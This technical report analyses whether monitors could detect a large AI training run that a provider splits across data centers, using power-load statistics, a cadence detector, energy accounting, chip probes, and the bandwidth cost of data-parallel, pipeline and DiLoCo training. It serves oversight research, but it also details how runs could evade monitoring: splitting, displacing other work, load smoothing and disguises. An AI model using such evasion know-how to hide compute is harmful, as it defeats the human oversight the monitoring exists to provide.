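A monitor who relied on the level of load alone would have trouble detecting a run of 10^26 FLOP even if the provider didn't split it. The whole run's load could fit within the daily swing in demand at one site with 330 MW of other load, and several existing campuses are bigger than that.

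Splitting the run across sites makes the most difference at 10^27 FLOP. A run of that size would add 20% to the load at a single 1 GW site, more than three times the daily swing. To bring the increase down to 6%, the provider would need about four campuses as large as Stargate Abilene had become by November 2026, all busy with other work. The largest providers may have that much capacity, but a small one won't.

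A run of 10^28 FLOP would be very hard to hide. It would need 33 GW of other load from one provider, and Epoch AI considers it plausible that all the AI data centers in the United States together will have more than 50 GW of capacity by 2030. If ordinary variation (v) were 30% rather than 6%, however, 6.7 GW would be enough. The result depends more on v than on any other number in the calculation, and v also has the weakest public evidence.

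The same formula gives the largest run a provider could absorb, which in megawatts is v times the provider's combined load. Recent chips drawing one megawatt for 100 days complete about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. A provider with 5 GW of other load and v at 6.13% could therefore fit in a run of about 300 MW, or 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP over 100 days.

### Why weeks of readings change the answer

Comparing the added load with a site's daily swing makes the run seem easier to hide than it is, because the swing reverses within hours while a run lasts for weeks or months. Dividing the 200 MW run among four 1 GW sites adds 50 MW to each. That is less than each site's daily swing of about 61 MW, so no single hour would look unusual. But if the monitor averages the readings over each day, most of the swing cancels out, and the 50 MW remains in every daily average for 100 days.

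Further averaging helps less when the remaining variation persists from day to day, as it does in real loads. In Li's reconstruction, the correlation between the load at one hour and the load 24 hours later was 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement. If daily averages were correlated that strongly from one day to the next, and the correlation shrank by the same factor with each further day, 30 of them would carry less information than two independent ones. If each day's deviation from normal were instead independent of the day before, the average of 30 days would typically stray less than a fifth as far as a single day's.

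That is too pessimistic, because the 0.95 correlation also reflects the fleet's growth, which makes neighboring days look alike. With a correlation of 0.5, the 30 days would be equivalent to about ten independent readings. A monitor would have to measure the correlation at each site, preferably while the operator was adding no equipment.

Growth is the more serious difficulty, because new capacity causes a lasting rise in load, as a training run does. Alibaba's fleet gained 18 MW in about six months, almost as much as a 10^26 run would add. At that pace, a site's load would rise by about 20% during a 100-day run. If the monitor can't explain the growth, the relevant v is closer to 20% than 6%, and 1 GW of combined load can hide an additional 200 MW. Such expansion is not unusual. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity at a single data center has doubled every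 seven months since August 2024.

Adding capacity leaves evidence that a training run does not, though, because someone has to deliver the chips, install transformers and cooling, and often put up a building. A monitor who knows when equipment arrived can subtract the load it should add and examine what is left. If load rises by 50 MW at a site that has installed nothing new, the monitor would have reason to ask the operator why, especially if the load falls back three months later. An ordinary customer's job could produce the same pattern, but the operator should be able to name the customer.

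Even a complete list of equipment shows only how much power a site can draw. If the run occupies the new building, the equipment there accounts for the whole increase in load, but the monitor still doesn't know what the chips are doing.

### Runs that replace other work

The calculations above assume that the run adds its full power to the site's load. That is true only if its chips would otherwise have been switched off. If they would have been on, the meter registers only the difference between the power they draw for the run and the power they would have drawn without it.

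Starting a run on chips that are already on but idle raises a site's load by slightly less than the run draws. The four-H100 server in Chaudhary and colleagues' model draws 2,491 W on average when busy and 420 W when idle. Starting a run on 1,000 of these servers while they were idle would raise the load by 2.1 MW, although they would then draw 2.5 MW. If they had already been training another model, the load would barely change.

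Replacing inference falls in between. In the settings and measurements Li used, chips that serve users online draw roughly 43–64% of their rated power, and H100s in training average about 69–87%. At the midpoints of these ranges, a training run that displaced online inference would add only about 30% of its own power. A 200 MW run would then raise the total load by about 60 MW, or 15 MW at each of four sites, and a combined load of 1 GW, rather than 3.3 GW, would be enough to absorb it.

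New runs probably often replace other jobs, too, because cloud providers try to keep expensive chips busy. In Alibaba's fleet, unused chips drew only 1.6% of the computing equipment's power. A large new job in a fleet like that has to wait for new capacity or take chips from other work. Jobs that Alibaba labels low priority and can interrupt at short notice used about 20% of the power that the chips drew for customers' work. If AI power divides roughly equally among training, experiments and inference, as Epoch AI estimates, much of the work that a run might displace draws power at about the same level as the run.

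Customers whose work is displaced have to wait, or the provider has to run their jobs at another site, where the load will rise instead. If neither happens, the provider loses the revenue from those jobs for as long as the run lasts. A 200 MW run lasting 100 days would displace a great deal of work, and customers and accountants might notice that before anyone monitoring electricity did.

Load readings are almost useless for detecting a run that takes over chips that were already training. To hide such a run, the sites' combined load only has to be as large as the run's power, rather than 16 times as large. A flat load record is therefore no evidence that a site has stayed out of a run. The record still gives an upper limit, because a site that never draws more than 80 MW cannot be contributing more than that. To find a run within that limit, the monitor would need a signal that depends on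 what the chips are doing, such as the cadence.

### Adding up the meters

When a run does add load, a monitor who can meter several sites can detect it more easily by adding their readings together than by examining each site separately. If the sites' loads vary independently, adding the readings from N sites makes the run stand out √N times as much as it does at one site.

This is because the run's shares add up in full when the sites' readings are summed, while random variation partly cancels. If each site's load varies independently around its expected level with a standard deviation of σ, its variance is σ². The variances of independent quantities add, so the sum of N readings has a variance of Nσ² and a standard deviation of only σ√N.

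Sites that rise and fall together give a smaller gain. If every pair of sites has a correlation ρ, each pair adds 2ρσ² to the variance of the sum. There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the total variance is

Nσ² × [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

Li measured this effect with a synchrony ratio, R, which divides the actual variation of the sum by the variation it would have if the parts were independent. For N equal sites, R is the square root of the bracket above, and the gain from adding the sites' meter readings together is √N/R. That gain is √N if the sites vary independently (R = 1), but there is no gain if they vary in perfect lockstep (R = √N).

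R was 1.76 across the clusters in Alibaba's fleet, and almost the same for ten clusters that stayed in steady use. If those ten were equal in size, adding their meter readings together would improve detection by a factor of 1.8, compared with 3.2 if the clusters were independent. This implies a correlation between clusters of about 0.23. At that correlation, combining four sites improves detection by a factor of 1.5 instead of 2, and the gain can't exceed about 2.1 however many sites are combined.

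In the 200 MW run at four sites, each site's load might typically vary by about 20 MW after the monitor has averaged it and allowed for new equipment. The 50 MW rise at one site is then 2.5 times the typical variation. If the variation follows a bell curve, a rise that large would occur by chance about once in 160 tries. If the four sites vary independently, their combined rise is 5 times the typical variation in their total load, which would occur by chance about once in 3.5 million tries. With Alibaba's correlation, the ratio is 3.8, or about once in 16,000. Real loads jump when big jobs start and stop, so large rises will occur by chance more often than a bell curve implies, but the sum is still much stronger evidence than any one site's reading.

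The same reasoning shows how much more ordinary load a provider would need if the monitor added up the right meters. The table treats the 6.13% as random variation at each site.

| Size of each site | Sites needed if the monitor judges each alone | Sites needed if it adds meters, correlation 0.23 | Sites needed if it adds meters, independent sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 4 | 6 | 11 |
| 100 MW | 33 | 67 | 1,065 |

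*Author's calculation for a 200 MW run.*

The two columns for summed meters differ greatly for small sites. If small sites' loads varied independently, splitting a run among dozens of them would fail to hide it from a monitor who added up their meters, because the total would be so steady that the run would stand out. Even a modest correlation between the sites' loads would remove most of the monitor's advantage.

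A monitor can correct for the loads moving together if the cause is known. Li found that the time of day and the day of the week explained about 15% of the excess, and that including changes in capacity raised the explained share to 34%. The rest might come from maintenance, new model releases or many customers submitting jobs at once, but the records don't show which. With ten meters, correcting for the known part would raise the gain only from 1.8 to about 2.1.

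Sites that are further apart might behave differently from Alibaba's clusters. Different weather and time zones would tend to make their loads rise and fall at different times, but ordinary jobs that a provider divides among sites would still make the loads correlated. Chaudhary and colleagues include such jobs in their model as a cause of correlation, along with shared weather and bursts of new work. A joint rise at several sites therefore suggests that they share a job, but it doesn't show that the job is the large training run the monitor is looking for.

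Li's ratio of 0.23 also covers only fairly short changes in load, because Li subtracted a weekly moving average before calculating it. Slower changes matter most for detecting a 100-day run. These might be more closely correlated across sites if a provider installs a new generation of chips everywhere in the same few months, or less closely correlated if its buildings open at different times. The ratio is therefore a reasonable guide to how sites' loads vary together within a week, but a much weaker guide to how they grow.

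Finally, the monitor has to add up the right meters. Suppose a provider has M sites and only N of them take part in the run. If the sites are equal and independent, adding all M readings gives a ratio of P/(σ√M), which is higher than the ratio at a single participating site only if M is less than N². For a run at four of a provider's 20 sites, the total for all 20 is slightly weaker evidence than the reading at any one of the four.

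The monitor could test every possible group of four instead, but 20 sites form 4,845 such groups. A test with a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce about five false alarms per search, even if no run existed. Adding up meter readings works much better when other evidence, such as a dedicated fiber link, has narrowed down which sites could be working together.

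## Whether training can still be recognised in each site's power

A run that takes over chips from other training barely changes a site's overall load, but it still makes the site's power rise and fall with every training step. In simulations, a monitor with a modest meter could recognize this pattern in almost every five-minute stretch of readings when the run drew most of the site's power, and apparently also when it drew only a fifth. A run split among big campuses may draw 5% or less of the power at each, and the simulations did not test shares nearly that small.

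### Why the chips' power moves together

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, reports that a chip's power can fall from near its rated maximum to near its idle level when it stops calculating to exchange results. The chips in a synchronous run do this together, so the combined swing grows in proportion to their number.

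*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* puts the power swing at 667 W for each H100, or 66.7 MW for 100,000 of them. If the chips calculate for 80% of each step, part of this swing is a smooth wave that repeats once per step and rises and falls by 24.9 MW around the average. The rest consists of faster ripples at multiples of the step rate.

Companies have seen swings of about this size. *Balance of power* (Gan and Ranganathan, 2025) describes swings of tens of megawatts at Google that could repeat every few seconds for weeks or months. *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025) cites a Google chart that shows swings of about 1.5 MW at an ordinary cloud data center and 15 MW at an AI data center. It also cites Meta's report of swings of tens of megawatts on the Llama 3 cluster, which had only about 30 MW of computing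 equipment. Meta's figure includes the jumps when a run starts, stops or saves its progress, so not all of it comes from the training cadence.

Splitting a run doesn't necessarily make these swings small. If a provider divided a 200 MW run among four sites, and each part's power dipped by 30% at every exchange, each meter would register a swing of about 15 MW, as large as the one in Google's chart. The swing is also easier to distinguish from a site's other variation than a change in overall load is. A site's load may vary by 6% over a day, but far too slowly to be mistaken for a cycle of a second or so.

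### How a detector follows the cadence

A real run's cadence varies over time. One overheated chip or congested network link can slow the whole run by tens of percent, for tens of seconds to hours. Breaking the readings down by frequency and looking for a sharp peak therefore works poorly. Kimpson and colleagues instead built a detector that follows the peak as it moves, using a method from sonar and searches for gravitational waves.

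They tested it on simulated power readings. In the basic simulation, one large training run accounts for 90% of the site's peak computing power, and four smaller training runs and four fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The large run completes 0.5 to 1.5 steps a second. Its chips calculate for 55–80% of each step, then the run's power drops by about 30% while they exchange results.

For comparison, the researchers simulated the same site running inference instead of the large training run. To make the test harder, they made the inference load fluctuate more than the training load at the relevant frequencies. But they gave it no steady rhythm, reasoning that a server constantly adds and removes users' requests.

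The detector examines five minutes of readings at a time. It cuts them into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures how strongly the power varies at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. It then searches for the best path through the frames, choosing one frequency in each. A path gains points when its frequency stands out from the others in that frame, and loses points when it jumps to a different frequency in the next. The final score is

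V = (1/36) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ].

Here kⱼ is the frequency that the path occupies in frame j, numbered from 1 to 23. L is the natural logarithm of the signal's strength at that frequency, divided by the median strength in the frame.

A training run's cadence usually changes slowly, so a path can follow it with little penalty. Random fluctuations are strongest at a different frequency in each frame, so the penalty cancels most of what a path gains by following them. In one example, five minutes of inference scored 0.73, below the alarm level of about 0.91.

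The researchers set that level so that the alarm would sound in 1% of five-minute periods without the large run. The detector caught every run whose cadence typically wandered by up to 0.4 cycles a second, and 96% of those that wandered by 1.5 cycles a second, the most tested. A test for a fixed peak caught 98% of runs with no wander, but only 59% of those that wandered by 0.1 cycles a second.

A false-alarm rate of 1% is still too high for continuous use. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a site without a large run would cause about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore accumulated evidence over consecutive periods, and the combined test raised a false alarm on 3 of 2,000 simulated days.

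### What the meter has to record

The detector needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. A one-second average covers a whole cycle of a pattern that repeats every second, so the high and low parts cancel out. With one-second averages, detection fell to 32% even when the meter took 20 readings a second.

With one reading a second, the rate grid operators already use, the detector caught only 33% of runs. Two readings a second are enough only because a fast cycle then shows up as a slower one, which the detector can find. A meter that filters out fast cycles before taking its readings would need about 3.4 readings a second. Both rates are modest, and the clamp-on device that takes ten readings a second would meet them if it averaged each reading over a short enough time.

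The detector's frequency range may be a bigger problem than the meter. In *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems*, Xie, Kim and colleagues (2026) found training steps of about 10–13 seconds in power measurements from single servers. The detector looks for cycles of roughly 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, so it would miss the main cycle of such a run, though it might pick up the faster fluctuations. Inference on these servers had a cycle of about 0.75 seconds, which is within the detector's range.

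Those were only five recordings, and a single server is a poor guide to a run on tens of thousands of chips. But the recordings conflict with the simulation's assumption that inference has no steady rhythm. They also suggest that a monitor should search for slower cycles, which Kimpson and colleagues say is possible with longer frames. Choukse and colleagues report power swings that repeat at intervals from a second or less to tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job.

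### When the run is a small share of the load

Kimpson and colleagues tested how much other work would hide a large run by lowering the run's share of the simulated load in steps from 90% to 20%. The detector detected every run at every share. This is the most relevant published result for a split run, because splitting lowers the run's share of the load at each site.

The appendix makes the result less reassuring. As the large run shrank, the smaller training runs and fine-tuning jobs grew to fill the gap. When the large run's share was 20%, each of the other eight jobs had 10%, and there was no inference. All of those jobs have rhythms, and the detector responds to a steady rhythm from any job. If the researchers had set the alarm level using a site that mostly ran inference, the eight other jobs might have triggered the alarm even without the large run.

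The test therefore doesn't show that the detector could find a training run that makes up 20% of a site's load when serving users makes up the rest. In a separate test that came a little closer to this case but used different detection rules, a run that shared the meter equally with unrelated work set off the alarm every time. However, that run's share of the load was much larger than 20%.

Splitting a run could easily bring its share of each site's load below both figures. A 200 MW run divided equally among four sites, each drawing 1 GW for other work, would make up about 5% of the load at each. An undivided 20 MW run at one of those sites would make up about 2%. Both shares are far outside the tested range, so extrapolating to them from 20% would be a guess.

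The monitor could make the run a larger share of the measured load by metering each building instead of the whole site. If the run's 50 MW at one of those sites were all in a single building that drew 100 MW, the run would be half of that building's load. Chips that exchange a lot of data usually sit close together, as Meta's did for Llama 4, so metering each building could bring many split runs back within the tested range. The monitor would need many more meters and permission to install them inside the campus.

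### Why a small share might still stand out

A small share of a big site may be easier to detect than the percentage suggests. Suppose that n chips work on the run and that each one's power swings by a. Since they swing together, the total swing is n × a. Suppose also that m other chips each vary by a typical amount b, independently of one another, so that their total varies by only b × √m. The ratio between the two is

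n × a / (b × √m).

If the site doubles in size and the run keeps its 5% share, n and m both double and the ratio rises by a factor of √2. Kimpson and colleagues make the same argument about independent inference servers, but they didn't test it on a simulated campus.

For a site with 100,000 chips, of which 5,000 work on the run, the ratio would be about 16, a strong signal, if a and b were equal and the other chips varied independently. But large models run on groups of chips even when they only serve users, and the chips in a group vary together. If each group has g chips, the background variation becomes b × √(g × m), and the ratio falls to 2 with groups of 64 and to 0.5 with groups of 1,000.

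The detector could work at a lower ratio than these figures imply, because the cadence is concentrated at one frequency while random variation is spread over many. Finding out how much lower would take a simulation or, better, power readings from a real campus.

Other training runs are a more serious problem, because the chips in one job vary their power together and the variation doesn't cancel out. If another customer's training job used 10,000 chips at the same site, its power rhythm would be about twice as strong as the 5,000-chip run's. Epoch AI estimates that roughly two-thirds of AI power goes to training and experiments, which implies that many large cloud sites have several such rhythms at any time. A detector that only reports whether a training rhythm is present would therefore raise an alarm almost constantly.

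The monitor would instead have to separate the rhythms and estimate the size of each job. The size of the swing gives only a rough estimate, because a 15 MW swing could come from a 50 MW job whose power dips by 30% or from a 16 MW job whose power dips by 95%. Both depths appear in published descriptions, so an estimate based on the swing alone could be wrong by a factor of three.

### Whether matching cadences could link the sites

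In synchronous training, all sites must keep the same cadence, which could help a monitor connect them. But a match at one moment is weak evidence. If unrelated jobs had cadences spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 cycles a second, two of them would fall into the same detector frequency step about one time in 16. Two sites with five training jobs each would have 25 possible pairs, so one or two would probably match by chance.

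A cadence that drifts in the same way at several sites would be much better evidence. A slowdown at one site, like a pause after a hardware fault, should affect all the others at once, and nothing would make unrelated jobs slow down together repeatedly over hours or days. This is an inference from how the training works, since Kimpson and colleagues simulated only one meter at a time.

With low-communication training, a meter at each site should record much the same rhythm as it would for a smaller, self-contained run, because the chips there still work in step with one another. This too is an inference, since the detection tests covered synchronous training and the researchers excluded runs whose chips don't work in regular steps.

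Low-communication training would make it harder to link the sites to one another through their power use. Each site trains a copy of the same model, so their power might rise and fall at a similar pace, but different chips or settings would make the pace differ. A slowdown at one site also wouldn't reach the others until the next exchange. The monitor might then be able to link the sites only by their exchanges. If every site pauses work during an exchange, the meters could record dips at all the sites at once, with many minutes between one dip and the next, but there may be no dip if the chips keep calculating during the exchange.

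### Smoothing and disguise

Kimpson and colleagues tested eight kinds of disguise. Only one hid a large fraction of five-minute periods from the detector, and in small-scale tests, training a model to the same standard with that disguise took 93–267% more compute. Over a full day of readings, the detector still caught at least 87% of the runs that used it.

Smoothing is a bigger practical problem because operators have good reasons to do it openly, so a monitor can't treat it as a sign of concealment. Repeated swings in power draw can wear out a data center's electrical equipment and, at some frequencies, damage generators on the grid. Utilities may therefore limit how far and how fast a customer's load can move.

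The available methods differ in how much of the cadence they remove:

- Gan and Ranganathan report that Google adjusted the software that prepares work for its chips, and in a test case this cut the swings by nearly 50% with less than a 1% effect on performance.
- Choukse and colleagues simulated a feature of NVIDIA's GB200 chips that keeps power from falling below a set minimum. At the highest setting it used 10.5% more energy, and the chips' power could still vary by at least 20% of their rated maximum.
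- *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* reports that software which fills the gaps with extra work completely removed the training pulses on a cluster the size of a region.
- Batteries or similar storage can charge when the chips draw little power and discharge when they draw a lot. They can flatten the load without wasting much energy, but the equipment is expensive.

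Partial smoothing may not affect detection much when the run accounts for most of the metered power. In the simulations, halving the cadence's strength lowered detection by at most two percentage points, while removing 90–100% of it near the middle of the search range cut detection to about 45–63%. A run with a 5% share has a much smaller margin for detection, so even partial smoothing might hide it.

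If energy storage flattens the load, the monitor can put a meter between the storage and the chips. Kimpson and colleagues point out that a meter on the storage itself would also work, because the storage has to charge and discharge in time with the training. Both options are fairly easy if the batteries serve a whole building. But Choukse and colleagues conclude that storage is best placed inside each rack. The meter would then have to be much closer to the chips.

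Splitting a run could make smoothing less necessary. Choukse and colleagues give the example of a utility that allows a 100 MW job to swing by no more than 10 MW. At a single site, a 30% dip in the job's power would break that limit. If the job were split evenly among four sites, the same dip would be only 7.5 MW at each, so the operator could meet a 10 MW limit at every site without smoothing. Each site's power would still rise and fall with the same cadence, but by a smaller amount.

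### Loads that look like training

Even a clear detection shows only that something at the site follows a regular schedule. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that didn't train a model, including a repetitive non-AI program, a periodic stream of inference requests and a cycle in the hardware's own power controls. Detection rules that perfectly separated training from ordinary inference still labeled all five as training at least 97% of the time.

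Some of these could occur at a site whose operator has done nothing wrong. Offline inference, for example, can repeat the same operations on many chips and produce a similar cycle. A monitor could keep a list of known rhythms at each site, but it would need access to the hardware to compile the list, and an operator who knew what was on it could exploit it.

The detection rates also come entirely from simulated power data. The training part of the simulation uses published measurements, but its developers couldn't check it closely against a whole data center because companies keep their power readings private. The researchers built the inference part themselves, and it has had no such check. They measured a single A100, an older NVIDIA chip, and its cadence changed its power by only about 0.4%. They expect a much deeper swing in a large run, where chips spend time waiting for one another,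 and the reports from Google, Meta and Microsoft support that expectation. But those reports don't show how the detector would perform at a busy cloud site.

### Recognising training is different from measuring it

The cadence is evidence of what kind of work a site is doing. To enforce a rule that limits runs above 10^26 FLOP, a monitor also needs to know how much computing was done, and the obvious way to estimate that is to measure energy use. In the companion paper, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much undeclared computing an operator could do before its total energy use became too high for the declared work to explain.

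One operation on an A100 used between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a range of about 25 times. Most of the difference came from the number format. Within one 16-bit format, the energy still ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mainly because some numbers take more energy to multiply than others.

A monitor who can't tell whether the declared work used a little energy or a lot has to allow for the higher figure, which leaves some energy unaccounted for. Let h be the fraction of the chip's capacity that the declared work occupies. In the same units, the unaccounted energy could power undeclared work of up to about 2.14h + 0.26, where the 0.26 comes from uncertainty about the chip's idle power. The undeclared work also has to fit into the remaining time, which limits it to 2 × (1 − h), since an A100 can run twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

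The two limits both equal 1.16 when h is 0.42. So in the worst case, a monitor who knows the energy total and the declared number format can't rule out undeclared work equal to 116% of everything the chip could have done in the declared format. That may be too pessimistic, because it assumes every uncertainty favors the operator at once. The most the researchers hid in an actual test was 41%.

Extra checks could lower the bound to 5.9% of capacity. The monitor would have to rerun the declared work on its own chips, know the clock speed of the operator's chips and narrow down their idle power. It would also have to assume that any undeclared work uses at least as much energy per operation as the less energy-intensive of two language-model components that the researchers measured. No method for reading the clock speed independently is ready for use.

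All of these figures come from single A100s, and the paper doesn't extend them to a whole data center. If the 6% held across a provider's fleet, a provider with about 17 times as many chips as a run needed could still fit the run within that 6%. Dividing the run among sites wouldn't change that total, but the provider would have to explain only a share of the run at each site.

### Probes on single chips

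A sensor on an individual chip avoids dilution, because the rest of the campus doesn't affect its readings. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* describes a probe that recorded the current of one NVIDIA H200 chip ten million times a second. A classifier used five-second recordings to tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, on models that weren't in its training data.

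Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead built a detector using only examples of the chip's permitted work. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including training that the operator had tried to disguise. However, if the operator runs training while the permitted work is being recorded, the detector may later miss training without any sign of failure. The method is also better suited to a chip that is only supposed to run inference than to one at a cloud provider, where customers can legitimately run almost anything.

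To use such probes against a split run, the monitor would need access to chips inside every site. It would then have good evidence that particular chips were training a model, but a chip's current doesn't show which other chips, nearby or in another region, are training the same model.

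## What splitting a run costs in bandwidth and efficiency

Chips at different sites can train one model only if they keep exchanging data. For a model of one trillion parameters, a synchronous run needs a link of roughly 3–64 trillion bits per second (Tbps). A large provider can afford that, and the run may take only a few percent longer than at one site. Low-communication training needs about 1% of that bandwidth or less, but the largest well-documented run trained this way used only about 0.5% of the computing in a 10^26 FLOP run.

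### What the sites send each other

A provider can divide a synchronous run between sites by data or by layers. In data parallelism, every site holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of each batch. Each site uses its share to calculate a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that shows how to adjust that parameter. The sites then average their gradients and all make the same adjustment, so their copies stay identical. The traffic between sites depends on the size of the model, not on how much text the batch contains.

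In pipeline parallelism, the site with the first layers sends its intermediate results, called activations, to the site with the next layers. After the last layer, gradients travel back through the sites in reverse order. To keep all the sites busy, the developer cuts each batch into many microbatches and sends them through one after another. Here the traffic grows with the amount of text, and a late message can leave the next site idle.

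### An example with one trillion parameters

Suppose two sites train a one-trillion-parameter model by data parallelism and exchange gradients as 16-bit numbers. Each site then sends the other 16 terabits per exchange. If a step takes 5 seconds and the exchange is spread over the whole step, the link has to carry 16 / 5 = 3.2 Tbps in each direction. If the chips instead stop to wait for the exchange, and the developer limits the wait to 250 milliseconds (5% of the step), the link has to carry 16 / 0.25 = 64 Tbps in each direction.

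A real run would probably fall between the two. The gradient for a layer is ready before the chips have finished with the layers below it, so the sites can start exchanging it while the chips are still calculating. Li and colleagues report that in Meta's setup, only the first layer's exchange can't overlap with calculation.

Distance adds a delay that more bandwidth cannot remove. A round trip between sites 1,000 km apart takes light in fiber at least 10 ms. If the sites need only one round trip per step, a 250 ms limit leaves 240 ms to send the data, which raises the required bandwidth only from 64 to 67 Tbps.

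Both figures are achievable. Epoch AI assumes that one pair of fibers carries 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second (Gbps) each, or about 51 Tbps, so two pairs would be enough. StorageReview reports that WhiteFiber's 83 km link between two data centers carried 111.2 Tbps in a field test, with a round-trip time of 0.9 ms. That is more than the example needs, and WhiteFiber is much smaller than the big cloud providers.

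At the prices in an Epoch AI study, laying a new 1,000 km cable underground would cost about $53 million, and the server racks for a 200 MW run would cost about $3 billion. A provider that already owns fiber along the route would pay much less for the connection.

Pipeline parallelism doesn't necessarily reduce the traffic. Suppose the model passes 16,384 numbers per token (a word or piece of a word) from one layer to the next, and each batch has 63 million tokens, the largest batch that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for its V3 model. One crossing between sites then carries about 16.5 terabits in each direction per step, almost the same as the gradient exchange. If the developer assigns layers to the sites in alternating groups, which keeps the chips busier, the data crosses between sites many times per step, which multiplies the traffic.

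### Epoch AI's design for 23 sites

Epoch AI has designed a far larger split, which would spread a 10 GW run over 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near an existing gas power plant with roughly 300–800 MW of spare capacity. A 4,800 km fiber network would join the sites in a ring. The run would train a model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them used for each token, on 2,000 trillion tokens.

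The size of the batch determines how often the sites have to exchange results. Past a certain point, adding text to a batch barely improves the adjustment, so a developer can't lengthen the steps indefinitely. Epoch AI extrapolated from published research that the largest useful batch is 1.1 billion tokens. At that size, the run takes about 1.8 million steps, so each step can take 4.8 seconds if the run is to finish in 100 days.

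Each exchange involves 72 trillion 16-bit numbers, or about 1,150 terabits. The design sends data both ways around the ring, so each link carries slightly less than the size of the model in each direction, however many sites take part. At 6 petabits (6,000 terabits) per second, sending the data takes about 190 ms, and the light's travel time adds 24 ms. The total of about 220 ms is within the 250 ms limit. Even if the chips were idle during every exchange, the 100-day run would take at most five days longer.

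The network would cost about $410 million. The cable accounts for $290 million of that, most of it for installing the fiber, and about 240 optical switches at each site account for the other $120 million. Building the data centers would cost about $90 billion, and filling them with server racks another $150 billion. So a link with 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable, would add less than 1% to the cost of construction.

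The design's weakest assumption is its batch size. If the largest useful batch were 63 million tokens, as in DeepSeek's run, the same training would take about 32 million steps of 0.27 seconds. A 220 ms exchange at each step would add about 80% to the training time unless the chips kept calculating during it. The extrapolation to larger batches may well be right, since larger training runs seem to tolerate them, but nobody has trained a model on as much text as this run would use.

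The estimate also leaves out some drawbacks that are hard to price. Epoch AI notes that a company would need permits in several states and that every link is one more thing that can fail during the run. It expects companies to prefer a single large campus where they can get one.

The runs that could be hidden from a monitor in ordinary load are much smaller than a 10 GW run. A 200 MW run needs a fiftieth of the power, and probably a much smaller model. If a large provider can afford the network for 10 GW, it can also afford the network to split a run of 10^27 FLOP.

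### What Meta found in production and tests

Synchronous training has worked well for Meta over short distances. In its runs on more than 100,000 GPUs, 11.3% of network traffic passed between buildings, according to Li and colleagues. Switches marked fewer than one in 10,000 of those packets as having met congestion, even though the links between buildings were oversubscribed, meaning they could carry only a third to an eighth of what the chips could send if they all transmitted at once.

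To test the effect of slower links, the researchers trained a 17-billion-parameter model on 64 H100s and reduced the capacity between the two halves of the cluster. Up to a ratio of 1:4, dividing the data between the halves (data parallelism) and dividing the layers performed about equally well. At 1:16, data parallelism was 28% faster with a large batch, because its traffic crosses the link only twice per step, but dividing the layers was faster with a small batch.

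It also reversed for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts. Data parallelism still has to synchronise every expert, while the activations that pipeline parallelism sends stay the same size. On 128 GPUs at 1:16, a model with 128 experts trained 49% faster with pipeline parallelism. Many leading models now use experts. If only a small part of the trillion-parameter model works on each token, that example is a hard case, because the chips finish their calculations sooner but have just as much to exchange.

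Longer links slowed training modestly as long as they lost no packets. In a simulation of a 100,000-GPU job, raising the delay from 50 to 1,000 microseconds, equivalent to about 200 km of fiber, lengthened each step by 7% with data parallelism and 10% with pipeline parallelism. When the network also lost one packet in 5,000, the same increase in delay lengthened steps by 30% and 93%, respectively. Replacing a lost packet takes at least one more round trip, and the simulated network also resent everything that followed it. Meta's links between regions lose packets more than 20 times as often as links inside a building.

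These results look worse than Epoch AI's, although the distances are much shorter. This is probably because more exchanges happen one after another. Epoch AI's estimate involves one trip around the ring of sites per step and assumes that almost no packets need resending. In one of Meta's simulated setups, each step involved 62 exchanges among groups of 1,024 GPUs. If each of 62 round trips had to wait for the one before, together they would take 0.62 seconds between sites 1,000 km apart and lengthen a 5-second step by 12%.

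Much of that slowdown comes from settings Meta chose for a single building, which engineers can change. For example, combining gradients inside each building before sending them made the 17-billion-parameter run almost 7% faster at 1:16. An automatic search found settings that made steps up to 65% faster than with the production settings on the small test clusters, but only 1–8% faster in the 100,000-GPU simulation. Meta tested whole training steps only at delays equivalent to up to about 400 km, so the results don't establish how much efficiency a run between Wisconsin and Atlanta would lose.

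In May 2025 NVIDIA tested a longer distance, using data parallelism to train a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centers 1,000 km apart, according to Epoch AI. StorageReview describes similar work that NVIDIA published with Oracle's cloud business. NVIDIA put the efficiency at about 96% of what a single site would achieve. If the sites sent 16-bit gradients, each exchange was about 5.4 terabits, a third of the size in the example. The result supports the view that a well-engineered synchronous run loses only a few percent of its efficiency at this distance, though a speed test can't show whether such a link would stay reliable for months.

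### How low-communication training works

A provider without terabit links can let each site work alone for longer. The best-known method is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. It has an inner and an outer step. Each of M sites starts from the same parameters, θ_old, and takes H ordinary training steps on its own data. These are the inner steps. Site m ends with parameters θ_m, and the sites average how far they have moved:

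Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_m).

The outer step then treats Δ as a gradient and uses it to update θ_old. Simply subtracting Δ would give the average of the sites' models. DiLoCo adds momentum, which carries over part of the previous outer steps, and this works much better than plain averaging. Every site then continues from the new parameters.

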